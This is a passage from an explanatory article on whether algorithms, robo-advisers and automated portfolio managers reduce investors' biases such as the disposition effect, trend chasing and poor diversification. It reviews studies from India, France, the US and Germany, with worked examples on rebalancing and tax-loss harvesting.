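The median gain was 5.1 points among investors who were very averse to risk and 3.3 among the rest, a difference too large to put down to chance. Low earners gained 4.1 points and high earners 2.8, but that difference could be chance. UCLouvain, where D'Hondt and De Winne work, lists among the published article's highlights that people with little education or low incomes stand to gain significantly. In the working paper, though, better educated investors gained slightly more than less educated ones, 3.5 points against 2.8,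 and that difference could also be chance.

An investor choosing today would compare the program with an index fund. Over the whole period, the median alter ego trailed an S&P 500 ETF by about six percentage points a year and beat an ETF that follows the Belgian market by about four. The machine-learning program earned more from a handful of familiar shares than their owners had, but an investor could have earned more still by buying and holding the American fund.

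### An AI stock picker tested on the past

Professional fund managers did even worse against a program in a Stanford simulation. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), deHaan, Lee and colleagues had a machine-learning program rework the actual holdings of American share funds every quarter from 1990 to 2020, using only public information. The managers had beaten their benchmarks by about $2.8 million a quarter per fund, and the program's changes added about $17.1 million more. This was a back-test, a test of a strategy on past prices, which tends to overstate what the strategy would have earned. The program used methods and computing power that nobody had in 1990. Researchers also chose its inputs after decades of work on which variables predict returns, so some hindsight can slip in even if the program never sees future prices. The simulation did not include other programs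 making the same trades. If many funds had bought the same shares for the same reasons, prices would have risen until most of the profit was gone. The result suggests that managers left a lot of public information unused, but it does not show how much of this was due to bias and how much to the difficulty of reading so much data.

### Individuals against algorithmic firms in India

People and programs trade with each other for real money in India's market for futures and options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or an index. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, reported in September 2024 that 93% of more than ten million individual traders lost money over the three years to March 2024. Together they lost over 1.8 trillion rupees, or about $21 billion, after costs.

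In the last of those years, firms trading their own money made about 330 billion rupees before costs and foreign investors made about 280 billion, while individuals and other traders lost about 610 billion. The gains equal the losses because these contracts only move money between traders. Algorithms produced 96% of the trading firms' profits and 97% of the foreign investors'. SEBI reported in July 2025 that individuals' net losses were about 1.06 trillion rupees in the year to March 2025, up 41% on the year before, and that 91% of individual traders lost money.

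These figures don't show how much money individuals lose to bias, because the firms have other advantages. Many of them are market makers, which offer to buy and sell the same contract at the same time and earn the difference in price without predicting where the market will go. Individuals pay that difference even if they trade rationally.

Fast trading adds to that income and protects it. Suppose the index jumps and an option's value rises from 100 rupees to 120. An individual who had offered to sell the option at 105 needs time to notice and cancel the order. The firm's program can buy it from her within a fraction of a second and gain 15 rupees. The firm's own offers are less exposed to such losses because its program withdraws them just as fast.

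Capital matters most for selling options. The seller collects a modest payment each time and occasionally faces a very large loss. A big firm can spread that risk over thousands of contracts and offset much of it by trading the underlying shares. An individual with a small account can seldom afford to, and one bad day may force her to stop trading before later gains can make up the loss.

Bias probably still plays a part. SEBI found that more than three quarters of those who lost money went on trading after consecutive years of losses, which looks like the overconfidence that Odean suspected in American accounts. But an individual who replaced her own judgement with a simple program would still be slower than the firms and pay the difference between buying and selling prices, as well as fees and taxes on every trade. Over the three years, such costs came to about 500 billion rupees, more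 than a quarter of individuals' total losses.

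## Does advice that investors may ignore reduce the biases?

A recommendation tool, unlike a trading program, leaves decisions to the investor. If the tool recommends that Ruth sell her shares in the carmaker at $25, she can still hold out for $40. The tool reduces her biases only if its advice is free of them and she acts on it. Advice from human advisers must meet the same two conditions, and research suggests that it often fails one or both.

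### Advisers who make their clients' mistakes

Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero compared financial advisers' recommendations with how the advisers invested their own money. The advisers typically invested just as they told their clients to, according to the review of the evidence in Andries, Bonelli and Sraer's *Financial Advisors and Investors’ Bias* (2024). They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little.

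Bad advice can come from an adviser's own mistaken beliefs as well as from conflicts of interest, which people usually blame. An adviser who earns commission gains when her clients trade. *Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto and Rossi, 2020) cites research in which accounts with an adviser did worse than accounts without one, largely because they traded more and so produced more commission. But an adviser who makes the same mistakes with her own money as with her clients' evidently believes in her advice, so a ban on commissions would not stop her from recommending last year's best fund.

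The advisers whom Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero studied dealt only in mutual funds. Investors show less of a disposition effect with funds than with shares they pick themselves, so the study provides little evidence on whether advisers reduce the effect.

### When advisers stopped seeing purchase prices

Andries and colleagues studied the share trades of 7,494 clients of Portzamparc, a French broker for wealthy investors, from February 2016 to May 2021. About 60% of the clients had a personal adviser, and all of them made the final decision on every trade. Clients with an adviser had a smaller disposition effect than those without. But clients without one held smaller and less diversified portfolios and traded more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who wants advice. Nobody in the data gained or lost an adviser, so the same client could not be compared with and without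 one.

A change in the broker's software gave a better test. Until January 2018, the advisers' screens showed the average price each client had paid for each share and highlighted the gains and losses. The broker then removed this information from the advisers' screens, but clients could still see it on theirs. If advisers had been using it to persuade clients to sell losing shares, the disposition effect should have grown after the change. If advisers had shared or indulged their clients' reluctance to sell at a loss, the effect should have shrunk.

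Before the screens changed, clients who spoke to their adviser every week or two were 1.5 times as likely to realise a gain as a loss, about the same as clients who rarely spoke to theirs. Afterwards the ratio for the frequent talkers fell to 1.1, significantly below that of the other group. The broker had assigned clients to these groups when they joined, so nobody switched groups in response to the new screens. Before the change, the advisers seem to have been worsening their clients' bias towards selling winners.

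The effect on returns is harder to interpret. After the change, clients in frequent contact with an adviser earned about 20 basis points a month more than the others, or 2.4 percentage points a year. A smaller disposition effect can hardly have added that much to the return on everything they owned, because these clients traded rarely. Andries and colleagues consider the result consistent with Odean's 3.4-point gap, but that gap applies only to the shares an investor sells. The extra return came mostly from holding more shares that had recently risen, and it was no longer significant after an adjustment for such known sources of return. The broker had also added an indicator of recent price trends to the advisers' screens at the same time, but Andries and colleagues found that it did not affect how clients sold.

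### Good advice that few people follow

Unbiased advice does not help investors who ignore it. In 2012, Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues reported on investors who could get unbiased advice on their portfolios. According to Brière and Bianchi's *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice* (2022), the investors who most needed the advice were the least likely to obtain it, and those who obtained it hardly followed it. Lambrecht and colleagues add that the advice had no significant effect on the group that received it, although it improved the portfolios of those who followed it.

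An average can hide a benefit to a few clients. If following the advice raised returns by one percentage point a year and five clients in 100 followed it, the average gain across all 100 would be 0.05 points, too small to detect. Even if those five did better than the rest, the advice might not be the reason, because people who carry out a whole list of trades may differ from others in ways that improve their results anyway.

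D'Acunto and Rossi attribute much of investors' failure to follow advice to the effort involved. An investor who receives a recommended portfolio must usually work out which trades will produce it and then place each one. She might follow the advice more often if a tool did this for her.

### An optimiser for Indian shareholders

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied a tool of this kind. A large Indian broker introduced it in July 2015 as a free service for clients who already had human advisers. When a client opens it from her online account, it loads the shares she owns and proposes new weights for them. It may also add shares from a list of up to 15 widely traded ones that the broker selects. She does not have to put in more money. A chart compares the risk and expected return of her current portfolio with those of the proposed one,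 and she can place all the trades with one click.

Unless the client asks for something else, which happens in fewer than 5% of cases, the tool looks for the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio. For shares that move independently of each other, the best weight for each share is proportional to μ / σ², as in the rule for the Belgian alter egos, except that μ is now the expected return above the risk-free rate. Suppose two shares both have an expected excess return of 6%, with volatilities of 20% and 40%. Their ratios are 0.06/0.04 = 1.5 and 0.06/0.16 = 0.375, so the tool would put 80% in the first share and 20% in the second. That portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of 0.34, compared with 0.27 for an equal split.

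Most shares move together, and the tool accounts for this too. If the correlation between the two shares were 0.8, the best weights would be 133% and −33%, which means selling borrowed shares in the second company to buy more of the first. The tool rules out negative weights, so it would put everything in the first share. A client who owns many similar shares can therefore end up with fewer after she uses it.

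The tool estimates volatilities and correlations from three years of daily prices. These estimates are noisy, and an optimiser tends to invest heavily in assets whose estimates happen to be too favourable. To limit this, the tool uses shrinkage, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. The broker's research team supplies the expected returns, according to D'Acunto and Rossi.

The calculation ignores what the client paid for a share, but D'Acunto and colleagues warn that it is likely to favour shares that have risen strongly in recent years. A tool that did this would tend to keep winners and sell losers, the opposite of the disposition effect, whether or not that was profitable.

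### What changed after clients used it

About 11,000 of the roughly 265,000 clients who traded during the study used the tool. They resembled the others in age and sex, but their accounts were larger (a median of about 313,000 rupees, against 72,000), and they traded about 50% more. The shares they bought trailed the market by 2.6% over the next three months, while those that other clients bought trailed it by 3.6%. Because of these differences, D'Acunto and colleagues compared users with their own past. They also studied days when the broker asked its human advisers to phone clients and promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with a control group whom advisers tried to reach on the same day, but who did not pick up and did not use the tool in the following 30 days.

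| Change after first use | Users against their own past | Clients who answered against clients who missed the call |
|---|---|---|
| PGR minus PLR, in points | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Days of rising prices among the five before a purchase | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Extra tendency to sell the best performers, in points | −5.7 | −5.8 |
| Number of stocks held | +0.16 | +0.34 (not significant) |
| Yearly volatility relative to the market, in points | −2.1 | +0.7 (not significant) |
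| Portfolio return relative to the market, in points a month | +0.5 | +3.1 |
| Trading fees, in rupees a month | +155 | +319 (borderline) |

Before clients used the tool, they realised gains at a rate about two percentage points higher than losses, so a 0.6-point fall in that gap reduced their disposition effect by about 30%. The two-point gap isn't directly comparable with the five-point gap that Odean found, because Odean counted only days on which an investor sold something, while D'Acunto and colleagues counted every day.

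The evidence on trend chasing is weaker. Before clients used the tool, the shares they bought had risen on an average of 2.45 of the previous five trading days, slightly less than half. By this measure the average client was not chasing trends, so there was little bias for the tool to reduce. The average fell by 0.03 days, about 1%, after clients started using it. The five-day window is also too short to identify an investor like Ruth, who bought shares in the chipmaker because they had doubled in a year.

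The third habit is the rank effect, a tendency to sell the best and worst performers in a portfolio more readily than those in between. Users' tendency to sell their best performers fell by about a quarter, but their tendency to sell their worst performers did not change significantly. The best performers are usually winners, so this result overlaps heavily with the fall in the disposition effect and adds little independent evidence.

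Clients who had owned one or two stocks roughly doubled their holdings to two to four stocks on average, and their portfolios' volatility fell most. Even in this group, only about 38% held more stocks a month after using the tool than a month before. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, as expected from an optimiser that drops similar shares. Returns improved significantly only for clients who had been poorly diversified.

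*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019), the published version, reached the same main conclusions. All three biases declined, undiversified clients got better returns with less volatility, and well-diversified clients traded more. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising (Digest summary)* (Butt, 2019) puts the dividing line at ten stocks and reports no significant change in performance for clients who held more. D'Acunto and Rossi say in their review that, if anything, diversified clients' returns fell after trading fees. The effect sizes given here come from the 2018 working paper.

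### Were the clients who answered the phone different?

The missed calls provide a clever comparison, but they may not be random. An (2018), in *Discussion on "The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising"*, points out that some people ignore their broker's calls because they do not want the advice. These clients might have changed their habits less than others even if they had answered.

The way the groups were formed adds to this problem. The treated clients had answered the phone and agreed to try the tool. The control group included people who would have refused, and excluded anyone who missed the call but was keen enough to try the tool within a month. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would have given a smaller estimate with less selection bias, as Bianchi and Brière's comparison of employees with and without the offer did in France.

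The estimated effect on returns suggests that the two groups did differ, or that chance played a large part. A gain of 3.1 points in one month would come to about 37 points a year, far more than better diversification could plausibly deliver. It was also six times the gain that users made compared with their own past, even though the clients' volatility did not fall. The comparison uses only 542 observations. The estimates for the disposition effect are more believable because the two methods produce similar estimates and the missed-calls method uses 2,766 observations.

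### Did the investors change, or only their trades?

D'Acunto and colleagues also split the clients who had shown a disposition effect into four groups by its size. About 60% of the least biased group improved after using the tool, compared with almost 85% of the most biased group. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, would produce the same pattern even if the tool did not help the most biased clients more.

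Suppose that every client's true bias score is 2 points and never changes, and that in any period luck adds 4 points, subtracts 4 or does nothing, with equal chances. Clients will score 6, 2 or −2. Of those who scored 6 before using the tool, two thirds will score lower next time, while only one third of those who scored 2 will do so. The most biased clients will seem to improve most, although nobody has changed. Scores from small accounts are noisier, and improvement was indeed most common among clients with five stocks or fewer.

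Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the average fall of 0.6 points, because the average covers all users, not only those who started with high scores. It could explain the fall only if people tended to try the tool just after an unusually biased period.

The fall may also be partly mechanical. Imagine a client who holds equal numbers of winners and losers. In the half-year before she tries the optimiser, she sells six winners and three losers. In the next half-year she again chooses to sell six winners and three losers, but the optimiser's single batch of trades also sells two losers. Her total is now six winners and five losers, so her measured disposition effect has shrunk by two thirds, although her own decisions are as biased as before. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be mechanical or could come from learning, and their estimates combine the two.

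The median user tried the tool only once. The excitement of a new tool may explain some of the effect, according to An, who finds it hard to see why one recommendation about diversification should change how people sell. Excitement would also fit the increase in logins, about one extra day a month. The trading records end in January 2017, a year and a half after the launch, and many clients first used the tool in the middle of 2016, so the period is too short to show whether the change lasted.

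The gain from the smaller bias is also modest. If the disposition effect costs an investor 0.2 to 0.7 points a year, removing 30% of it is worth 0.06 to 0.2 points, or $30 to $105 a year on a $50,000 account. But users' trading fees rose by 155 rupees a month, or 15%. If that increase lasted, it would cost about 1,860 rupees a year, or 0.17 points on the average user's account of 1.1 million rupees, which could cancel most of the benefit. The extra fees fell mainly on clients who were already well diversified and had the least to gain from the tool.

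The broker's interests may be relevant here. An notes that a true follower of the theory behind the optimiser would buy a diversified portfolio and then trade very little, whereas a broker that charges for trades would want clients to trade often. Nobody has shown that the Indian broker designed its tool to encourage trading. Still, An's proposed measure, the Sharpe ratio after fees, would show whether clients as a whole were better off, which changes in the number of biased trades cannot.

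### Alerts for French savers

The French tool for workplace savings plans that Bianchi and Brière studied also leaves decisions to the saver, but it sends her email alerts. If she accepts its initial allocation, the tool carries it out. After that, she has to act on the alerts herself.

By November 2018, about 8,000 companies had offered the service to 646,884 employees. Of these, 189,918 began signing up and 14,576 subscribed, or about 2.3% of those with access. No subscriber cancelled during the study. Employees paid for the service themselves, and many had small balances and little experience of the stock market, so cost or unfamiliarity may have put some off.

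Those who did subscribe behaved differently from Bhattacharya's investors. They spent more time on the savings website and invested more in their plans, with a larger part in shares. According to TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics summary, they rebalanced more often after an alert and usually followed the tool when they did. Their risk-adjusted returns after fees rose, and Brière and Bianchi attribute most of this to better rebalancing. The gains were larger for savers with smaller portfolios and lower bonuses.

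Subscribers had chosen the service, so Brière and Bianchi checked these results in several ways besides comparing employees who were offered it with those who were not. One check used cut-offs in the tool's algorithm. Two savers with almost the same questionnaire answers may fall on either side of a cut-off and get different recommendations, so a later gap between their portfolios is probably due to the advice. Another check used the proportion of a saver's colleagues who had subscribed, on the reasoning that people who see colleagues sign up are more likely to do so themselves. This check is weaker, because colleagues also share an employer, a pay round and office conversations about money.

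The results held up, but they cover only about 15 months of the service. The data came from the asset manager Amundi, whose research institute employs Brière, though the two researchers declare no material interest in the results.

In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2026) also calculated what subscribers would have earned if the tool had rebalanced for them automatically. Their returns would have been only slightly higher, so being able to ignore the alerts cost the average subscriber little. The calculation covers only people who were willing to subscribe, not the other 98%.

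The alerts worked, but in the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, reminders to sell at a planned price did not reduce the disposition effect. One likely reason is that selling a share at a loss requires a saver to admit that she made a mistake, whereas moving money between funds to restore a target does not. The French study is good evidence that advice can improve rebalancing, but it did not test whether advice helps people sell their losing shares.

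### How much advice helps in an experiment

Lambrecht and colleagues could measure the value of advice more exactly because they designed the assets and knew each participant's best portfolio. Each week, one of three equally likely outcomes determined the assets' value. The table shows what £100 invested in each asset became.

| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90 | £90 | £90 |
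| B | £280 | £10 | £10 |
| C | £10 | £280 | £10 |
| D | £120 | £120 | £36 |

Asset A works like cash that loses value to inflation. B and C are risky, but someone who holds equal amounts of both gets the same result in outcomes 1 and 2, which reduces her risk at no cost. An investor who puts £40 in A, £30 in B and £30 in C would end up with £123, £123 or £42, which is more than £100 in D would become in every outcome. D looks attractive because it gains in two of the three outcomes, but nobody should hold it, much as nobody should hold a fund that charges more than another fund tracking the same index.

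Participants could use A and B from the start, C from the fourth week and D from the seventh. One group had no help, and a second group saw the best portfolio for them each week but had to enter it themselves.

| | No help | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to a better portfolio in a given week | 19% | 40% |
| Held B and C in the right proportions | 22% | 48% |
| Money held in D | 14% | 6% |
| Held nothing but A in the last week | 39% | 25% |
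| Average loss from a poor choice of portfolio, out of £50 | £10.00 | £5.37 |

The last row measures the loss in certainty equivalents, the guaranteed sums that people would value as highly as their risky portfolios, so it accounts for risk as well as return. Advice cut this loss by almost half, and letting the program carry out its recommendations unless the participant objected cut the remaining loss by about half.

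Participants with advice still passed up a better portfolio in most weeks, although it was shown on the screen. Bad results do not seem to have turned them against the advice, because they strayed no further from it after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money. Many stopped looking, and only 42% of those with advice opened the platform in the last week. Others presumably disagreed with the advice. One participant wrote to the researchers that D was clearly the best asset on offer.

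Ignoring advice cost much more in this experiment than it did in France, probably because its prices moved so sharply. A participant with £20 in A and £30 in B had £18 and £3 after outcome 2, so the risky part fell from 60% to 14% of her portfolio in a week. A saver with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds would have only 62% in shares after a year in which shares rose by 10% and bonds stood still, so missing an alert would hardly matter to her. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people overlook good advice than of how much overlooking it costs them.

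### Who asks for advice and who keeps using it

Lambrecht and colleagues did not measure the disposition effect, but they describe two laboratory experiments by Back, Morana and Spann that did. The experiments, with 195 and 259 students, tested whether automated advice reduces the effect. Students who could request advice showed a smaller disposition effect than those who had none. Students asked for advice less often when the adviser had human-like features. Perhaps people are more reluctant to admit a mistake to something that resembles a person, as they may be with a human adviser. Designers often make software seem more human to win users' trust, but here that was a drawback, because advice on request can only help people who request it.

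Results are mixed on whether people trust algorithms. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it outperforms a human, but use it more willingly if they can adjust its answers slightly, which is an argument for leaving investors some control. Other researchers have found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. In investment experiments, one study found that participants were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human, and another found no strong preference.

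In simulated trading experiments, part of a University of Pisa project, Gaudeul and Giannetti found another reason why people drop good advice. The algorithms used an asset's past price movements to calculate how likely it was to rise. In the earlier example of a stock that is equally likely to be good or bad, two falls in a row reduce the chance of a rise in the next period from 50% to 36%, so a program designed to maximise returns will recommend selling.

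Advice of this kind should help an investor who misjudges the odds more than one who knows them and cannot bring herself to sell.

Whether participants adopted an algorithm depended mainly on how well they had done with its advice compared with on their own. That comparison is sensible over many years, but luck decides much of the result over a few rounds of trading or a few months in a real account. An investor whose own picks happened to do well will conclude that she does not need the advice, even if she holds her losing investments longer than other investors do.

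## What changes when software trades the account itself?

An automated manager places the trades itself, so there is no advice for Ruth to ignore. She hands over the decision to sell the carmaker at a loss, along with the choice of what to buy and when, and the software follows rules that leave no room for regret or overconfidence. This doesn't make her more willing to sell at a loss herself, but while her money stays there, her habits in picking and trading securities should not affect it.

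### Selling what has risen and buying what has fallen

Rebalancing makes the software trade against recent price movements, which is the opposite of what a trend chaser does. Suppose a client puts $50,000 into a plan with a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and bond prices don't change. If shares rise by 30%, her $30,000 in shares becomes $39,000, or 66% of the account. That is more than five points above the target, so the software sells $3,600 of shares and buys bonds. If shares fall by 30% instead, they make up only 51% of the account, and the software sells $3,600 of bonds to buy more shares.

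Rebalancing raises her return when prices reverse and lowers it when they keep moving in the same direction. If shares rise another 30% after the first 30% rise, the rebalanced account ends at $69,620 and an untouched one at $70,700. If shares instead fall back to their starting price, the rebalanced account ends at $50,831 and the untouched one at $50,000. The more dependable benefit of rebalancing is that it keeps the client close to the risk she agreed to.

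### What Vanguard's software changed

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied Personal Advisor Services, a Vanguard service that managed more money in 2019 than all other American automated managers combined. A human adviser explains the plan to each new client, and once the client accepts it, the software makes the trades. It checks each account every quarter and trades if the holdings have moved far from their targets.

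The 55,202 clients in the study had managed their own investments until they signed up between 2015 and 2017, and all stayed for at least six months. Their average age was 64, and the median portfolio was worth about $408,000.

| Average client | One month before joining | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds, as a share of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
| International funds, as a share of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
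| Shares, directly or through funds | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds, directly or through funds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Yearly cost of the funds, in basis points | 23 | 10 |

Home bias fell considerably. Most of the clients' money went into a few index funds, with about 28% of their wealth in American shares and 18% in foreign ones. Foreign companies therefore made up roughly two fifths of the shares in these funds. Another 11% of the clients' wealth was in foreign bonds.

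Unlike Ruth, these clients had only 4% of their wealth in individual shares before they joined, so they had few losing shares to hold on to. The study is therefore good evidence about diversification and cost, but it has little bearing on the disposition effect.

### A better portfolio with a lower return

Rossi and Utkus compared portfolios before and after using the same method as Calvet and colleagues in Sweden, inferring expected returns from a pricing model with a world share index as the benchmark. The average expected return above the risk-free rate fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03% a year, but volatility fell much more, from 9.29% to 7.82%. The average Sharpe ratio rose 16%, from 0.329 to 0.382.

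A portfolio with a lower expected return can still be better if it is expected to earn more than the old portfolio mixed with enough cash to match its risk. A client with the average portfolio from before the switch could lower her volatility to 7.82% by moving 16% of her money into cash, which would reduce her expected excess return to 2.71%. The software's portfolio has the same volatility and an expected excess return of 3.03%, which is 0.32 points a year higher. But a client who had been happy with her old level of risk and only wanted as much money as possible would expect to end up with slightly less after the switch.

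Fees reduce the gain. The client's funds now cost 10 basis points a year instead of 23, but Vanguard charged another 30 for the service on assets below $5 million. In total she pays 40 basis points a year, 17 more than before, which is about $690 a year on the median portfolio.

The pricing model excludes fees. Subtracting them from both portfolios cuts the advantage at equal risk from 0.32 points to about 0.11. This is a rough estimate based on averages, and a client who had been paying 1% for her funds would do much better.

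Clients also get things for the fee that a Sharpe ratio does not measure, such as a retirement plan and free time. They eventually spent about half an hour less a month on Vanguard's website, which Rossi and Utkus value at roughly $450 a year. Rossi and Utkus assume the clients were still working and earned $72 an hour, which is doubtful for people with an average age of 64.

Clients who had held no shares gained most, with a rise of almost 0.3 in their Sharpe ratio, and the gain shrank quickly as the proportion previously held in shares rose from zero to 10%. That proportion was by far the best predictor of how much a client would gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from investing money that had been held in cash, and less from correcting the choices of active investors.

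Rossi and Utkus warn that their results are "descriptive rather than causal", because clients chose to sign up. The software placed the trades that produced the new portfolios, but a client who had just resolved to stop hoarding cash might have bought an index fund on her own. Vanguard also supplied the data, and Utkus worked there until 2020.

In an earlier draft, *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), Rossi and Utkus looked at the returns clients actually earned over periods of up to three years. Risk-adjusted performance improved, again mainly because risk fell, while average returns changed less.

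### A German bank's marketing campaigns

In *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) could test whether investors changing their minds explained such results. They studied an online bank in Germany that launched an automated service in 2014. By October 2017, 11,145 people had joined, including 4,488 existing clients of the bank, so the researchers could follow the same people before and after they joined.

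Clients of this service keep more control than Vanguard's do. The client enters the amount to invest, her time horizon and the risk she will accept, and the software proposes a mix of assets. She must then choose index-tracking funds, actively managed funds or a combination, with no default, and she can replace any fund the software suggests.

After joining, clients' average proportion of their portfolio in risky assets rose by 9.5 points from 44.6%. The proportion of their shareholdings in German companies and funds fell by 10.1 points from 35.4%. The proportion in index funds rose by 20.6 points from about 12%. People who had managed their own money changed most. Those who had previously used one of the bank's human advisers raised their proportion in index funds by only 4.7 points.

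Automation can raise or lower clients' risk. At Vanguard the software lowered volatility, while in Germany it raised clients' exposure to risky assets. The extra risk was an improvement only if the clients in Germany had been too cautious.

Clients' buying turnover also rose by 3.6 points, or 48%, even though Loos and colleagues left out the first two months to avoid counting the initial investment. Selling turnover hardly changed, so this doesn't look like the overtrading that Odean found. The service's regular savings plans may explain the extra buying. Loos and colleagues had not yet calculated what the extra trades cost.

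The bank advertised the service to its existing clients in waves and chose at random when to contact each one. Loos and colleagues reasoned that clients who joined without prompting were the most likely to have just changed their minds about investing. If such changes explained the results, the effects should have been larger for these clients than for those who joined after hearing from the bank, but they were smaller. Among clients the bank had contacted, those who joined within 30 days changed about as much as those who took longer, except that their diversification improved more.

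This makes a change of heart a less likely explanation, but it does not rule one out. The bank timed its message at random, but clients still decided whether to respond, and the message may have appealed most to those already thinking of changing their portfolios.

In 2014 and 2015 the bank targeted more than 106,000 clients with the offer and randomly left out about 7,000 others. Comparing everyone in the two groups would be a cleaner test because it would show the effect of the offer itself, as in the French study. Loos and colleagues planned this analysis but had not carried it out in their 2024 draft.

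### When the alternative is a handful of shares

Automation should do more for people who pick their own shares. In 2016 Wealthfront, an American automated manager, offered a free online tool that analysed visitors' brokerage accounts and showed them the portfolios they would get as clients. *Automated Financial Management* (Reher and Sun, 2019) compared 2,654 of these accounts with the proposed portfolios. The sample includes people who turned the proposal down, so the comparison doesn't depend on who signed up. However, the data cover only people curious enough to try the tool, and Sun worked for Wealthfront.

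| | Existing account | Automated portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return above the risk-free rate | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Volatility | 19.6% | 14.1% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Idiosyncratic risk, as a share of total variance | 44% | 16% |
| Total yearly fees, in basis points | 49 | 37 |

Here the automated portfolio was better on every measure, including fees. An investor who kept her volatility at 19.6% but had the automated portfolio's Sharpe ratio would expect a return about 2.7 percentage points higher a year. This difference is her return loss measured against that portfolio. The Sharpe ratio improved by about 69% for accounts with more than half their value in individual shares and by about 32% for the rest. Ruth, who holds shares in four companies, belongs in the group with the 69% improvement.

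These figures are expected returns on one day's holdings, so they show what a switch could achieve if the pricing models are right, not gains that investors had already earned.

### Who joined when the minimum fell

Many of the people who could gain from such a portfolio had too little money to get one. In July 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum account size from $5,000 to $500 without warning. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, used weekly deposit records to see who then joined.

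Americans in the second and third fifths by liquid wealth, who had about $1,000 to $42,000 in bank accounts, funds, shares and retirement plans, more than doubled their share of new clients, a rise of 16 percentage points. The poorest fifth still did not join.

Two details suggest that the minimum had been holding people back. The mix of clients was stable in the months before the cut and changed immediately afterwards. Before the cut, more than half of the clients from the middle group opened their accounts with exactly $5,000, and this clustering disappeared when the minimum fell. Wealthfront ran a television campaign around the same time, but Reher and Sokolinski found no sign that it accounted for the extra clients from this group.

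To estimate how much the new clients gained, they modelled a person who earns, saves and invests until retirement. They measured the gain as the percentage by which her yearly spending would have to rise, under the old minimum, to make her equally well off. The average was 0.77%, or about $308 a year for someone who spends $40,000 a year.

People over 55 gained 1.68%, and those 35 or younger gained 0.58%. Many young people would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum, so lowering it only let them start sooner. An older person with modest savings might never have reached it.

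Reher and Sokolinski then changed one feature of the automated portfolio at a time to find where the gain came from. Removing its better diversification cut the gain from 0.77% to 0.23%, and removing only its extra exposure to bonds cut the gain from 0.77% to 0.20%. These reductions add up to more than the full gain because the two effects overlap. Matching the portfolio's share-market exposure to that of the client's old account made almost no difference, because these investors already owned plenty of shares.

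The result depends heavily on what the new client would otherwise have held:

| Alternative to the automated portfolio | Gain from the lower minimum |
|---|---|
| The investor's own portfolio | 0.77% |
| A fund tracking the whole American share market | 0.72% |
| A target-date fund, which moves from shares to bonds as retirement approaches | 0.23% |

Someone with a cheap index fund would gain almost as much as a stock picker because the index fund holds only shares, while the model assumes a generous reward for the risk of holding bonds. That assumption is based on returns since 1960, which include more than three decades of mostly falling interest rates that pushed bond prices up. If bonds do less well in future, the gain will be smaller. An investor could also add a bond fund herself.

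The target-date fund is the closer substitute, since it already holds bonds and rebalances. The gain over that fund is worth about $92 a year to someone who spends $40,000. Reher and Sokolinski consider this a lower bound because they ignored the fund's $1,000 minimum.

Wealthfront charged no management fee on accounts below $10,000 at the time. A small saver who paid a flat monthly fee elsewhere could easily lose more to the fee than she gained.

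### Harvesting losses for tax

Tax-loss harvesting turns the disposition effect around, because the software sells the losers and keeps the winners.

Suppose a client's $10,000 holding in a share fund falls to $8,000. The software sells it and puts the $8,000 into a similar fund. She can set the realised loss of $2,000 against a profit elsewhere. If that profit came from an investment she had held for a year or less, and she pays 35% tax on such short-term gains, she saves $700.

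The new fund then recovers to $10,000, and she sells it after holding it for more than a year. Her gain is $2,000, so at a long-term rate of 15% she owes $300. If the software had done nothing, she would have owed no tax, because her original fund would have been back at its purchase price. Harvesting has therefore earned her $400, plus whatever the $700 earned in the meantime.

If she paid 15% on both kinds of gain, she would save $300 now and owe $300 later. Her only benefit would be the return on the $300 in the meantime, which would be $75 if it grew by 25% like the fund.

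The American wash-sale rule denies the deduction to anyone who buys the same security back within 30 days, so the software buys a similar fund instead. The client stays invested throughout, so harvesting is not a bet that losers will keep falling, and Odean's 3.4-point gap between winners and losers does not apply.

Chaudhuri, Burnham and Lo (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss-Harvesting Alpha*, estimated the benefit by simulating an investor in the 500 largest American companies from 1926 to 2018. Each month she sold every holding that was at a loss and bought it back. With the tax rates in the example above, this added 1.08% a year to her after-tax return. When the wash-sale rule applied and she held the money in cash for a month, the benefit fell to 0.82%.

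The benefit of tax-loss harvesting varied a great deal over time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Tax-Loss-Harvesting Alpha (Summary)* (Davis, 2020) reports 2.13% a year for 1926 to 1949, when prices were very volatile, 0.51% for the calm expansion from 1949 to 1972, and 0.81% for the latest period, from 1995. Trading costs reduced the long-run average by about 0.13 percentage points.

Several assumptions make these figures higher than an ordinary client should expect. The most important is that the investor always has other gains to offset. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the benefit was greatest in the Great Depression, when most investors had no gains and would have had to carry their losses forward. In their manuscript, applying a single 35% tax rate to all gains cut the benefit from 1.10% to 0.51%. The simulated investor also added 1% to her portfolio every month, and new purchases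 create new chances to harvest losses.

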